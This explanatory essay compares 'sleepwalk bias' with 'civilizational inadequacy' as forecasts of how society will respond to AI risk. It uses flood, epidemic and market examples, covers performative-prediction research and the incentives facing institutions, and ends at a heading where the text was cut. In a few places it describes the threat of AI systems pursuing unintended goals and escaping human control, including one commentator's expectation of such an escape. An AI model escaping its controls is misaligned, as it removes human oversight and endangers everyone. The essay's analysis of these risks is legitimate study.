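# Sleepwalk Bias and Civilizational Inadequacy: Two Expectations About How Society Will Respond to AI Risk

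## What do the two views claim, and how do they differ?

Sleepwalk bias is the tendency of forecasters to underestimate how much people will do to avoid a disaster they can see coming. The philosopher Stefan Schubert named it in a 2016 post on the forum LessWrong, *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*. Civilizational inadequacy is the claim that institutions' incentives and structure often keep them from making important, achievable improvements. Its best-known advocate is Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. In arguments over whether AI will cause a catastrophe, people usually cite sleepwalk bias as a reason to lower the estimated risk and civilizational inadequacy as a reason to raise it.

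In the catastrophe discussed here, AI systems more capable than people pursue goals that nobody meant them to have, and people lose control of the future. Any forecast of it depends heavily on how hard alignment is, meaning the task of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. It also depends heavily on the societal response, which is everything governments, companies, researchers and the public do to reduce the danger. That includes how many people work on alignment, whether a company holds back a product it does not trust, and what governments forbid. Any estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe assumes something about that response, even if only that things will go on as they are.

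### A flood forecast, with and without a levee

A town on a river faces a simpler version of the same problem (the figures are invented). Suppose hydrologists estimate a 40% chance that the river will top its banks in the next ten years. If the town does nothing, its chance of flooding is also 40%. This is a business-as-usual forecast, which assumes that no one takes further action against the danger. If the town builds a levee that would hold back nine such floods in ten, the chance falls to 4%. Both figures are conditional forecasts, meaning probabilities that assume a specified level of response.

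A resident can't predict a flood from either figure alone, because the risk depends on whether the council builds the levee. If there is a 75% chance that it will, the risk is 0.75 × 4% + 0.25 × 40% = 13%. This is an all-things-considered prediction, meaning one that accounts for everyone's likely actions. The 75% is the response parameter, which represents how strong a response the forecaster expects. A second forecaster who accepts all of the hydrology but gives the council only a 20% chance of building would put the risk at about 33%, roughly two and a half times as high.

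An engineer who tells the council "40%" to get the levee built is giving a warning, a statement of what will happen unless someone acts. Warnings and predictions are easy to confuse, and a prediction can also prompt people to act. If the second forecaster's 33% alarms the council into building the levee, her prediction is self-defeating, meaning it became less likely to come true because she made it. If the town hasn't flooded ten years later, that is then poor evidence that she reasoned badly.

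Forecasts of AI catastrophe have the same parts, though the response parameter can be hard to find. In episode *#72* of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gave a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and an 80% chance that humanity would then remain in charge of its future. Multiplying the 50% by the remaining 20% gives his 10% risk of catastrophe. The 80% combines a judgement about the technology with a guess about what people will do. Ord has written that his risk figures already allow for the efforts people will probably make as the dangers grow, and that they would be substantially higher under business as usual. A reader who lowers his 10% because "people will surely do something" therefore counts the response twice.

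### A claim about forecasters and a claim about institutions

Schubert claims that people who predict disasters too often assume that everyone concerned will sleepwalk into them. He offers this as one reason to worry somewhat less about existential risk (the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects), but grants that stronger opposing reasons could mean the overall estimate is still too optimistic. Yudkowsky's claim, which he states roughly in *Inadequacy and Modesty* (2017), the first chapter of his book *Inadequate Equilibria*, is that nobody should be surprised when an institution keeps making a mistake, even if respected experts have identified it and trillions of dollars are at stake. He does not think this of every institution. He says that financial markets price large companies' shares against one another about as well as anyone on Earth does anything. In a later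 chapter, *Living in an Inadequate World*, he adds that a sloppy analyst will find inadequacy whenever he looks for it, whether or not it is there.

The two claims are about different things, so they need different evidence. Testing for sleepwalk bias means comparing predictions with what people then did. Testing for inadequacy means checking whether anyone made the improvements that were within reach, which requires no forecast. A reader of Schubert's post offered the First World War, the sinking of the *Titanic* and the 2008 financial crisis as examples of the opposite bias. Schubert asked whether these were simply cases of sleepwalking, or cases where people had wrongly predicted that someone would act. Only wrong predictions of that sort would count against his claim that people overestimate how often sleepwalking happens.

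Both views can be true at once. Here, a response is adequate if it reduces the risk to some stated level. If institutions respond adequately to three in ten grave dangers, but forecasters on average expect them to do so for only one in ten, then institutions fail most of the time, much as Yudkowsky's view suggests, and forecasters are still far too pessimistic.

The two views conflict over the choice of a prior, the probability one starts from before looking at the evidence about the particular case. Someone persuaded by the inadequacy view starts with a low chance that the council builds, say 20%. Schubert argues for raising whatever figure forecasters give, but he supplies no starting figure and does not say how far to raise it. If the right correction is ten points, the council's chance of building rises from 20% to 30% and the town's chance of flooding falls from about 33% to about 29%.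 The size of the bias therefore matters a great deal, because a person could accept that it is real and common and still expect nearly the same outcome as before.

### Will people notice, will they act, and will it be enough?

Some of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one: whether people will notice a risk, whether they will act on it, and whether their action will be enough. In a town at risk of flooding, for example, the river gauges may climb for years before anyone reads them. The council may read the report but spend the money on something else, or it may build a two-metre wall against a three-metre flood. The town stays dry only if the answer to all three questions is yes, so the chances multiply. With a 90% chance of noticing, a 90% chance that those who notice will act, and a 30% chance that the action is enough, the town has a 24% chance of protecting itself.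 An observer can therefore expect the council to notice and act, and still expect the town to flood.

Whether the action is enough depends on the river as well as the council, since the same two-metre wall can be adequate on one river and useless on another. Two people with the same opinion of governments can therefore disagree about whether governments will handle AI adequately, only because one of them thinks alignment is much harder. Schubert's list of conditions that make sleepwalking likely has only two headings, seeing the disaster in time and being able to act, and he puts a problem that proves technically harder than people first thought under the second. Treating sufficiency as a separate question instead avoids mistaking the difficulty of a problem for a fact about society.

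### Muehlhauser's argument for hope, and his doubts

Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, put the case for expecting a good response and the case against it on a single page three years before Schubert's post. In *Will the world’s elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?* (2013), he asked whether the world's elite decision-makers would cope with human-level AI without the special efforts that Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom thought necessary. He then wrote out an argument that they would. He did not endorse it. He credited its basic structure to Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk, and added that Shulman did not necessarily endorse the details either. It runs as follows:

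1. If visible signals come before AI, elites will probably take safety measures.
2. Visible signals will probably come before AI.
3. So elites will probably take safety measures.
4. If they take safety measures, they will navigate the creation of AI just fine.

Muehlhauser supported the first premise by citing effective measures against asteroids and the large resources devoted to climate change. He also suggested that information becomes more available over time, and that personal and tribal selfishness motivates people to reduce AI risk in a way that it may not for climate change.

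The case for visible signals was mostly about how technology develops. New concepts often take years of tweaking before they work well, and performance in vision, speech, games and robotics had mostly risen along smooth curves. Tests of "human-level performance" on particular tasks would come more often as human-level AI got closer, and would shape what people believed. Researchers could chart an AI's ability to improve itself, and that ability probably requires most of what human-level AI requires, so it should not appear without warning.

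For the last step, he proposed that leaders can find the best experts by crude signs such as Nobel prizes, and that early AI systems might help solve the safety problems of later ones. He also proposed that designs whose tendency to act is easy to adjust may also be the easiest to build, and that arms races can be overcome.

Muehlhauser himself said that the argument was rough and not deductively valid. One weakness is that it chains together claims that are each only probable. If three premises each have an 80% chance of holding, given the ones before, all three hold only about half the time. Another weakness is that a signal such as a smooth curve on a speech test shows that capable AI is coming, not that it is dangerous, and people who see the curve may respond by investing. The argument seems to need something closer to a warning shot, meaning a visible, limited incident that shows a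 larger danger of the same kind, and none of the signals he listed is one.

He doubted that elites would act effectively, since they often fail to do so despite plenty of warning. He also saw a more than 10% chance that no visible signals will come before AI, and thought the safety measures will probably be insufficient. These doubts match the questions about acting, noticing and doing enough almost exactly, but they are not equally strong. If the chance of no signals is somewhat more than 10%, visible signals are still likely, so most of his pessimism has to come from the other two doubts.

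Climate change is cited as a reason for both hope and concern. Societies spend heavily on it, but Muehlhauser lists it with the Iraq War and the 2008 crisis as something elites have failed to handle wisely. These points are compatible because governments have noticed and acted on climate change but may not have done enough.

He asked readers for historical cases that resemble AI risk in some important way, and suggested nuclear weapons, recombinant DNA, chlorofluorocarbons, the Spanish flu and several others. He later posted many passages from audiobooks on policy-making and weapons programmes in the comments, saying he was doing only the "collection" stage of the project, not the analysis.

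A follow-up within weeks, *Elites and AI* (2013), gave Muehlhauser's own answer as "probably not" and collected other people's opinions. He warned that the quotations represented no particular group and were not strong evidence of anything. They do help show where the disagreement lies, because several of the pessimists accepted that people would notice. The cryptographer Wei Dai described a relatively optimistic scenario in which AI and its control both progressed steadily. He still thought that some system would eventually escape its controls and that any last-minute effort by elites would probably come too late. The economist James Miller imagined the United States and China racing even though both knew that haste could destroy the world, because each would fear that the other might not slow down.

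Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and one of the optimists, expected people to see clearly that human-level AI was coming some time before it arrived, perhaps years before. He thought that each hard problem of controlling AI would follow slightly easier ones with slightly lower stakes, so people would get practice. He also thought developers would have a strong economic reason to fix unsatisfactory control. Anna Salamon of MIRI observed that nobody benefits if AI escapes control and kills everyone, which gives rivals a reason to solve the problem together. Miller's race counters her argument only if each side believes it has a fair chance of winning safely.

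The former GiveWell researcher Jonah Sinick came closest to Schubert's later view. He wrote that people's ability to avert bad outcomes had surprised him, noting that only two nuclear weapons had ever been used although more than 10,000 existed. His surprise implies that he had expected people to do worse. But this is one forecaster's impression, and luck might explain much of the nuclear record.

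### From 2013 to 2023

- June 2013: Muehlhauser's question and his collection of opinions are both on LessWrong by the middle of the month.
- April 2016: Schubert names sleepwalk bias and, after readers' objections, adds his list of conditions that make sleepwalking likely.
- October and November 2017: Yudkowsky posts *Inadequate Equilibria* online in stages. The newsletter from MIRI (2017) gives 16 November as the date of the full book.
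- March 2020: Ord's book *The Precipice* appears, with a one in six chance of existential catastrophe this century from all causes together.
- April 2023: Rob Bensinger of MIRI argues that the case for AI catastrophe rests mostly on how hard it is to align and deploy AI safely, and needs only weak claims about society. Schubert's objection is that anyone who predicts, as opposed to warns, has to give the societal response a large place.
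- November 2023: Matthew Barnett takes up the question in an essay on the social response to AI risk.

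## Why might forecasters underestimate how people respond to danger?

Schubert opens *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* with a short list of failed forecasts. Karl Marx predicted that the ruling classes would fail to prevent a bloody revolution. Others predicted environmental disasters, resource shortages, and trouble from the Y2K computer bug. Schubert thinks that a catastrophe could have happened in most or all of these cases, and that people prevented it with determination and ingenuity that the forecasters had not accounted for.

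The list illustrates his claim but doesn't prove much. Russia's ruling class did not avert a revolution, so Marx was wrong about only some countries. A forecast of shortage can also fail because people dealt with the shortage or because none was coming, and only the first is a mistake about how society responds.

### Extended trends and disguised warnings

Schubert gives two causes for the bias. One is that extending an existing trend is easier than working out how people will act to stop it. The economics writer Noah Smith has the same complaint about the biologist Paul Ehrlich and other environmental forecasters of the 1960s and 70s. In a passage The Dispatch quotes, he writes that they were just drawing exponential curves, which leave out the countermeasures people take and the ways they adapt. He adds that these reactions only sometimes slow a trend enough to avoid catastrophe.

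It is tempting to extrapolate a trend without accounting for how people will respond, because their response is much harder to predict. If a hypothetical city uses 70% of its water supply and its use grows by 5% a year, a simple calculation shows that demand will overtake supply in a little over seven years. To predict whether the city will actually run out of water, a forecaster also has to guess when the council will raise prices, how households will react, and whether objectors will delay a new reservoir. If the response cuts growth to 1% a year, the city has about 36 years instead of seven.

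Extending a trend also leaves out reactions that make things worse, such as residents hoarding water because they heard it was running out. Extending trends therefore makes forecasts too pessimistic only if helpful reactions usually outweigh harmful ones. Schubert assumes they do. That seems reasonable for a water shortage, but less so for a danger that rivals might speed up by racing each other.

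The other cause is that people confuse warnings with predictions, as they might with the engineer's 40% in the flood example. Schubert thinks speakers often switch between the two without noticing. Anyone who later judges such a statement as a prediction will find it too pessimistic, even if it was a good warning.

He also sees why a speaker might prefer the blunter version. People who hear "there will be a disaster if nobody acts" know that somebody will act, so they have little reason to worry. A prediction of disaster that already counts everyone's likely efforts is much more alarming. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, a Substack essay that builds on Schubert's post, says that if climate scientists allow for society's adaptations, they may calm the worries that drive those adaptations. The essay suggests this is why scientists are often more conservative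 in their papers than in the popular media, but it gives no data on the size of the difference.

Forecasters who merely extend trends reason badly and end up too pessimistic, while those who phrase warnings as predictions may have accurate beliefs but publish more pessimistic forecasts. Readers have reason to lower the published risk estimate in both cases.

### Schubert's claim and Adams's law

A commenter on Schubert's post pointed out a much stronger claim by Scott Adams, the creator of *Dilbert*. Adams's "law of slow-moving disasters" holds that humanity finds a way to avoid any slow-moving disaster it can see coming. His examples were the famine that Thomas Malthus predicted, global nuclear war, the world running out of oil, and the American debt.

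Other readers found fault with all but one of these examples. Malthus had made a conditional claim, that food would run out if the population grew without limit. The American deficit might have been shrinking, but the debt was still growing. The Soviet Union's peaceful collapse surprised everyone and came after several near-launches of nuclear weapons, so it hardly shows that people saw a disaster coming and avoided it. One reader asked how many of the disasters on such lists had really been coming.

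The law also depends heavily on the words "can see", because after a disaster its defenders can always reply that people hadn't really seen it coming. That reply is harder to make about smoking, which doctors have known for more than half a century to be deadly and which still kills millions of people every year. The historical record also can't include a disaster that killed everyone, so survivors would find no past human extinction however lucky they had been.

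Adams applied the same idea to global warming in a blog post. According to *The Future?*, where the advocacy group FreedomWorks reproduced the post, he wrote that human resourcefulness had prevented every other predicted global doom, and that no climate model can predict that resourcefulness. But if resourcefulness is unpredictable, nobody can predict that there will be enough of it.

Schubert replied that his own claim is weaker, since it is only one consideration among others. A single clear counterexample would refute a law about every visible disaster, but Schubert's claim is about the average, so it can be true despite many counterexamples. For the same reason, we can infer little from it about any particular danger.

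He was also unsure whether people who study existential risk share the bias. It seems common, so it would be unsurprising if they did, but they have thought about these questions a great deal and may have overcome it or even overcorrected. He thought it would be dangerous to treat the bias as a reason to do less about existential risk, given the stakes and how few people were working on it. Optimistic predictions can also be self-defeating, because people who hear that someone will deal with a problem may leave it to others.

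### When is sleepwalking more likely?

After reading the objections, Schubert added five conditions that make sleepwalking more likely:

1. **Speed.** The catastrophe arrives too fast for people to react.
2. **Poor observability.** It is unclear whether the catastrophe will happen, or the people who could act can't easily see it coming. Schubert gives the financial crisis as an example and adds "possibly AGI", meaning artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do most of what people can.
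3. **Low salience.** People can see the danger, but it doesn't feel pressing enough, especially to voters, to override more immediate concerns. His example is climate change.
4. **Conflict or free-riding.** The parties are fighting each other, as in the First World War, or each would rather let the others bear the cost.
5. **Technical difficulty.** The problem is harder than people first thought.

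A forecaster can judge some of these factors in advance. For instance, she can usually tell whether countries have a reason to free-ride by looking at who pays and who benefits. But she can't foresee how much harder a technical problem will be than she expects, because if she could, she would already expect it to be that hard. The best she can do is ask how often similar problems have turned out harder than people expected, and add a margin.

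Schubert guessed that people don't distinguish enough between dangers that meet these conditions and dangers that don't. In his terms, predicted sleepwalking has less variance than actual sleepwalking. The invented figures below illustrate this.

| Danger | Actual chance that people sleepwalk | Forecasters' estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Slow, visible, cheap to fix | 5% | 45% |
| Slow and visible, but costly to fix | 20% | 50% |
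| Fast, hard to see, with rivals racing | 80% | 55% |
| Average | 35% | 50% |

As Schubert suspects, these forecasters are too pessimistic on average, by 15 points. But they are too optimistic by 25 points about the fast danger that is hard to see. Lowering all three estimates by 15 points would correct the average but increase that error to 40 points, with an estimate of 40% against an actual 80%. So even if sleepwalk bias is real, it isn't a reason to lower an estimate of AI risk until one has checked how many of the five conditions AI meets. Schubert similarly called for careful modelling of how much sleepwalking to expect for each existential risk.

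### How a forecast changes its own target

People can also react to the forecast itself, and when they do, its accuracy becomes harder to define.

Imagine a health agency that publishes the probability *p* of a serious epidemic next winter. The higher the figure, the more precautions people take, and the actual risk *r* that results is

*r* = 0.6 − 0.5*p*.

If the agency publishes zero, nobody takes precautions and the risk is 0.6. An analyst measures that risk and publishes 0.6, forgetting that people will read her forecast. They take precautions, and the risk falls to 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, half of what she announced. She corrects the figure to 0.3, people relax, and the risk rises to 0.45. Publishing 0.45 brings it to 0.375, and publishing 0.375 brings it to about 0.41. Each forecast misses by half as much as the one before, in the opposite direction, and the forecasts approach 0.4.

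Only a forecast of 0.4 comes true as stated. It solves *p* = 0.6 − 0.5*p*, and mathematicians call it a fixed point because putting it into the formula gives the same number back.

An exaggerated forecast keeps people safer than the accurate one. Publishing the accurate 0.4 leaves a risk of 0.4, while publishing 0.6 leaves a risk of only 0.3. An agency that cares more about preventing epidemics than about its record therefore has a reason to exaggerate, at least until people learn to discount what it publishes. The same formula illustrates Schubert's worry about complacency, since a reassuring forecast of 0.1 leaves a risk of 0.55.

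Rewarding forecasters for accuracy doesn't fully remove the temptation. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies forecasters who know that their forecasts affect the outcome. A proper scoring rule rewards a forecaster so that she does best by reporting her honest belief, provided that her report doesn't influence the event. One such rule, the Brier score, penalizes her by the square of the gap between her forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the epidemic happens and 0 if it doesn't. In the epidemic example, her expected penalty is lowest if she publishes 0.425, even though she knows that the risk will then be about 0.39. The slightly higher forecast pushes the risk further below one half, which makes the outcome easier to predict. This lowers her expected penalty by more than misstating the risk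 raises it.

The effect is modest with these numbers, but in Oesterheld and colleagues' simulations of a toy setting, the error was often larger than 5–10%. They also showed that for yes-or-no events, if the forecast's influence is limited, a scoring rule can make the highest-scoring report fall as close as one likes to a fixed point. No rule can do this for predictions over more than two outcomes. A published forecast can therefore be too high even when the forecaster has modelled everyone's reactions perfectly.

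### Can a public forecast always come true?

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that reactions of this kind make accurate public forecasts of the economy impossible. In the best-known reply, *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which affect nothing, from public ones, and showed that a public prediction can be correct even though people react to it. Herbert Simon made a similar argument about election polls that year.

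*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) explains the result with a drawing. The published forecast runs along the bottom of a square and the resulting outcome runs up the side, both from 0 to 1. Forecast and outcome are equal along the diagonal. The response curve starts on the left edge, on or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, on or below it. A pencil tracing the curve without leaving the paper or the square must touch the diagonal, and the point where it touches is a forecast that comes true. The argument requires only a bounded outcome and a continuous response, meaning one without sudden jumps.

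Forecasters may not be able to find such a forecast, even though it exists. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster has to know people's whole response, including how far they will believe her. If people in the epidemic example react only half as strongly as the agency assumes, the risk is 0.6 − 0.25*p*. The forecast that comes true is then 0.48, and if the agency publishes 0.4, the actual risk will be 0.5.

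Trial and error may not find the accurate forecast either. Palacio-Vera models people who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers choosing between two roads. The swings die down if people correct their expectations only partly after each mistake, but go on forever if they correct them fully. The agency would have the same trouble if each extra point in its forecast lowered the risk by a full point, so that *r* = 0.8 − *p*. The accurate forecast is still 0.4, but an agency that starts with a forecast of 0.6 and uses each resulting risk as its next forecast will alternate between 0.6 and 0.2 forever. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a related result for machine-learning models. Under certain conditions, retraining a model on data that its own predictions have altered will converge if the predictions' influence is weak enough.

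Sometimes no accurate forecast exists. Suppose the town whose chance of flooding is 40% without a levee and 4% with one will build the levee only if the published risk is above 30%. Any forecast above 30% gets the levee built and lowers the risk to 4%, while any forecast of 30% or less leaves the risk at 40%. Every forecast from 0 to 100% is therefore wrong. This happens because the actual risk jumps when the forecast passes 30%, rather than changing continuously with it.

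Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, give an example about Covid-19. Policy makers impose social distancing if the forecast probability of many infections is above one half, distancing always works, and its absence always brings many infections. The forecaster faces what they call the "prophet's dilemma", because whichever outcome the forecast makes more likely, the other one happens. Giving a separate forecast for each possible response, as with the 40% and the 4%, avoids this.

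A reader of the Substack essay thought such jumps were unusual, because the thing being predicted can itself be a probability, and probabilities tend to shift smoothly. The levee example partly supports him. If the council's threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 40%, the chance that it builds the levee rises steadily with the forecast, and publishing 21% leaves a risk of 21%. He made exceptions for forecasts that must name a single outcome, such as the winner of an election, and for cases where somebody deliberately tries to prove the forecaster wrong.

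Economists have found less artificial exceptions. Jordan's *On the Predictability of Economic Events* (1980) showed that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. A forecast that comes true may also be of little use. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) contains simple examples in which predictions match the outcomes exactly on average but explain none of the variation between them. If an agency gave each of a hundred cities a 40% chance of an epidemic, exactly forty might have one, but the forecast would not help any city tell whether it was more at risk than its neighbours.

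### What would count as evidence of the bias?

Published forecasts of disaster can turn out too high because the forecaster misjudged how people would respond, because she meant the forecast as a warning rather than a prediction, or because the forecast changed what people did. A list of failed predictions can't show which explanation is right, nor would a list of disasters that did happen refute Schubert's claim that forecasters underestimate how people respond to danger.

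In *Why we fail to prepare for disasters*, Harford (2020) lists years of warnings that a major hurricane could devastate New Orleans. In 2001 the Federal Emergency Management Agency called it one of the three most likely catastrophes facing the United States, and the local newspaper reported that the levees were inadequate. Hurricane Katrina flooded the city in 2005. People sleepwalked into that disaster, but it would count against Schubert's claim only if someone had forecast that the authorities would fix the levees in time.

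The reader who cited the First World War as a case of the opposite bias also mentioned Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941. That reader imagined onlookers who were sure that the diplomats would work something out, or that some of Hitler's generals would talk him out of it, but named nobody who had predicted this. Letters or newspaper articles from July 1914 that forecast a settlement would be evidence of that bias. The 2008 financial crisis may be easier to document, because traders who trusted the authorities to prevent a crash had money at stake.

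A proper test would compare how often forecasters wrongly expect people to sleepwalk with how often they wrongly expect people to act. Suppose that out of 100 forecasts, 30 wrongly predicted sleepwalking, 15 wrongly predicted action, and 55 got the response right. These forecasters overestimated sleepwalking by 15 cases in 100, no matter how many of the 55 ended in disaster.

*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) shows that selecting forecasts by what later happened biases the evaluation, even when the forecasts were good. If a forecaster correctly gives each of a hundred dangers a 30% chance, about thirty will strike. A critic who looks only at the other seventy will think the forecaster worried too much, while one who looks only at the thirty will think the forecaster underestimated every real disaster. Schubert's examples are nearly all disasters that didn't happen, and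 his commenters' replies are nearly all disasters that did.

An unbiased sample would therefore have to include every forecast that some set of people made in some period, regardless of the outcome. That includes forecasts newspapers rarely print, such as an official's dull remark that a problem is under control. Someone would also have to decide whether each statement was a prediction or a warning, and whether people's efforts, rather than luck or a mistaken theory, explain why each predicted disaster didn't happen. One of Schubert's commenters proposed collecting a representative sample of predictions and warnings, but said it would be pretty hard. Nobody appears to have done it, so estimates of the bias's size, and even its direction, rest on examples that people happened to remember.

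Forecasting the response itself would avoid some of these difficulties. The question "Will the council finish the levee by 2030?" has a clear answer and can be scored without knowing how dangerous the river was. If Schubert is right, forecasters who answer many such questions should find that people act more often than they predicted. The results wouldn't show whether those actions were adequate, since the council could finish the levee on time but build it too low.

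## Why might institutions fail to act on a danger they can see?

A council may believe a flood report and still not build the levee. In *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), Yudkowsky explains such cases by incentives. He thinks that institutions mostly produce whatever the people inside them gain by producing, and that those people often don't gain by protecting against a future danger. The council can therefore fail to act even if nobody on it is stupid or cruel. Much of the book is instead about when an outsider can reasonably believe that he knows better than the experts. That depends on how well the experts' institutions work, so Yudkowsky needed a theory of when they fail.

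### Efficient, inexploitable, adequate

The theory extends an idea from finance. A price is efficient relative to a person if that person can't predict its average change. Suppose a share has a 30% chance of rising by $10, a 20% chance of falling by $15 and a 50% chance of staying the same. The expected change is 0.3 × 10 − 0.2 × 15 = 0, so the price is efficient even though it may well move. If traders could predict a rise on average, they would buy, pushing the price up until the advantage was gone.

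Some prices are predictably wrong and stay wrong. In Yudkowsky's imaginary Boomville, 20,000 people who think house prices always rise are bidding for 10,000 houses. Ten thousand fund managers expect prices to fall, but they can't short-sell a house, which would mean borrowing it, selling it and buying it back later for less, so their opinion has almost no effect on the price. Yudkowsky calls such a market inefficient but inexploitable, because an observer can see the mistake but can't profit from it.

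Adequacy applies the same reasoning to things other than money. For example, part of a society is adequate at saving 10,000 lives for $100,000 if people have already taken all the obvious opportunities to do so, and inadequate at that price if some remain. The definition includes a price because every society leaves some expensive improvements undone, and would look hopeless compared with an imaginary society of geniuses.

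An institution can be adequate in Yudkowsky's sense without responding adequately to a danger, because an adequate response also depends on how hard the danger is to remove. For example, a council that took every cheap measure against flooding would be adequate in his sense even if the river came over the wall.

### People who decide but don't bear the results

Yudkowsky's best-known example is the Bank of Japan. He had concluded from economists' blogs that the Bank was creating too little money and that this was costing Japan trillions of dollars. When a friend asked how he could know this, part of his answer was that only the Bank controls Japan's money supply, and its governors receive no bonus when the economy grows. They therefore had little to gain personally from fixing the mistake. Traders who noticed it could price it into Japanese shares, but their trades did not correct the policy,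 and the people who would have gained from a correction had no power to make one.

Less than a month after that conversation, the Bank changed course. Under a new governor, Haruhiko Kuroda, and under heavy pressure from the newly elected prime minister, Shinzo Abe, it set out to double the money supply. Yudkowsky reports that real output, which had been falling, then grew by 2.3%.

He calls the example cherry-picked, and one period of good growth can't show what caused it. A reader of *Inadequate Equilibria* doubted that Japan had done so badly. Between 1992 and 2007, the reader wrote, Japanese output per working-age adult grew by 1.4% a year, compared with 2.0% in the United States, and Japanese unemployment never rose above 5.6%. Central banks also have reasons to be cautious, because the public may lose trust in one that keeps changing its methods. The reader argued that this wasn't a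 clear case of expert error, but didn't claim that the policy had been right.

Even if Yudkowsky was right about the economics, the case supports a weaker conclusion than people sometimes draw from it. He writes that he would not have been surprised by competent governors, or much surprised by incompetent ones. On this account, poor incentives remove a reason to trust an institution, but they aren't enough to show that it will probably fail. Someone who gives the council only a 20% chance of building the levee needs more evidence than the fact that councillors aren't paid for each house that stays dry. The Bank did eventually change its policy, after an election in which Abe had campaigned for the change.

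*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) examines incentives much closer to those of the flooded town, using data on American natural disasters, government spending and election results. Voters rewarded the president's party for delivering relief after a disaster, but not for spending money to prepare for one. Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar spent on preparedness prevents about $15 in future damage.

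That estimate is close to a direct measurement of inadequacy. If the next dollar of preparedness prevents $15 of damage, the government is failing to make a cheap and well-understood improvement, and the election results suggest why. A politician who strengthens a levee spends money now, but the flood may come under her successor, and if the levee holds, nobody sees the damage it prevented.

Voters do pay some attention to what officials do, though. Gasper and Reeves (2011) studied county-level results from presidential and gubernatorial elections between 1970 and 2006. Voters punished presidents and governors for severe weather damage, which no politician controls, but they reacted far more strongly to how those officials responded to it. Together, the two studies suggest that voters hold politicians responsible mainly for what voters can see. If so, politicians have less incentive to act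 on any danger where the useful work comes before the event, and less still if there might be no election afterwards.

An AI company can also make decisions whose harms would fall mostly on others. As an invented example, suppose releasing a system would earn a company $10 billion but carry a 1% chance of doing $5 trillion of damage to the world. The expected damage is $50 billion, so the release is bad for society. But if the company is worth $500 billion, it can't lose more than that. Its own expected loss is only $5 billion, which leaves it with an expected net gain of $5 billion from the release.

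Mismatched incentives explain carelessness about limited disasters better than carelessness about extinction, unless something else is also wrong. Anna Salamon's point that nobody benefits if AI kills everyone applies to executives and their families too. To accept that risk, they would have to think it tiny or believe that a rival will take it anyway.

### Knowledge that can't reach the people who decide

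Decision-makers may also be unable to tell whom to believe. Yudkowsky's example is the formula given to babies who are born with too little working bowel and need feeding through a vein. For decades, the fat in the standard American formula came from soybean oil. He cites a trial, taken from a popular diet book, in which 42 babies who already had liver damage received fish oil instead. Of these, 3 died and 1 needed a liver transplant (about 10% in total), compared with 12 deaths and 6 transplants among 49 babies on soybean oil (about 37%). In 2012, only one hospital in the United States could supply the fish oil formula, and selling it across state lines was illegal.

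The numbers are small, and Yudkowsky grants that no one had done the very large study that would settle the matter. He asks why the existing evidence didn't cause an uproar. Economists have a standard explanation for a similar problem in used-car sales. A seller knows that her car is sound and worth $10,000, but the buyer can't check, and every seller says the same thing. He offers $8,000 to allow for the risk of a dud. Some owners of good cars then refuse to sell, which makes the remaining cars worse on average and lowers the next offer further. Similarly, a doctor who warns that babies are dying needlessly sounds like the many other people who want attention for their causes, and the public has learned to discount them all.

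This problem is acute in AI safety. One professor may tell a minister that a system could escape human control, while another calls that fear science fiction. Companies have a commercial reason to call their products safe, and campaigners have a reason to sound alarmed. An honest expert can't easily prove her honesty. Muehlhauser's crude signs of expertise, such as Nobel prizes, help much less when the prizewinners disagree.

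Experts may also keep quiet. Yudkowsky wrote in 2017 that he often met AI researchers who worried about the safety of advanced systems but didn't dare say so. If that was common, officials who consulted AI researchers could have underestimated how worried those researchers were.

### Systems with more than one broken part

An individual can sometimes fix a problem by making a personal sacrifice, but Yudkowsky's model of academic research describes a case where this fails. In the model, some researcher will take on any project that earns at least two citations per day of work, and some funder will pay for any project that brings enough prestige. A project that would save many lives but bring neither citations nor prestige does not get done.

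If the funders care about saving lives, a single researcher willing to give up citations can solve the problem by taking the project to them. But if the funders want prestige, that researcher can't get money, and a lone funder who does care about lives can't find a qualified researcher. Researchers and funders have to change at the same time, and neither group can make the other do so. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, meaning that everyone is doing the best they can given what everyone else is doing. It can last for a long time even if everyone would be better off under another arrangement.

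Yudkowsky thinks his own field was an example. He recalls that before 2015 much effort went into making AI more capable and almost none into aligning it. His model can explain that neglect, but so can a lack of useful alignment work to do at the time. One has to look at the proposed research to decide between these explanations.

The race between AI developers has the same structure on a larger scale. A company that stops to do more safety testing may lose customers, investors and staff to one that doesn't. If a government forbids risky development, the work may move abroad. Each could truthfully say that its own restraint would achieve little, and this would keep James Miller's imagined race going.

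Systems like this may be less common than the theory's supporters think. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander gave the name "Moloch" to the force that traps people in arrangements they all hate. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that the extreme cases are plausible only in religious sects or very oppressive regimes, where those in charge control what people know. It also argues that formal models miss much of how people arrange their affairs.

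People sometimes escape this kind of failure. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, the editors of some scientific journals resigned together in protest at their publishers' prices and started new journals, and the researchers in their field followed them. This worked because a few dozen people who knew each other could agree to move on the same day. Agreement may be easier in frontier AI than in academic publishing, since it would need only a few companies and governments. But the editors all thought prices were too high, while AI developers disagree about how dangerous their systems are. A developer that secretly broke an agreement could also gain far more than a journal editor could.

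### Will there be an alarm?

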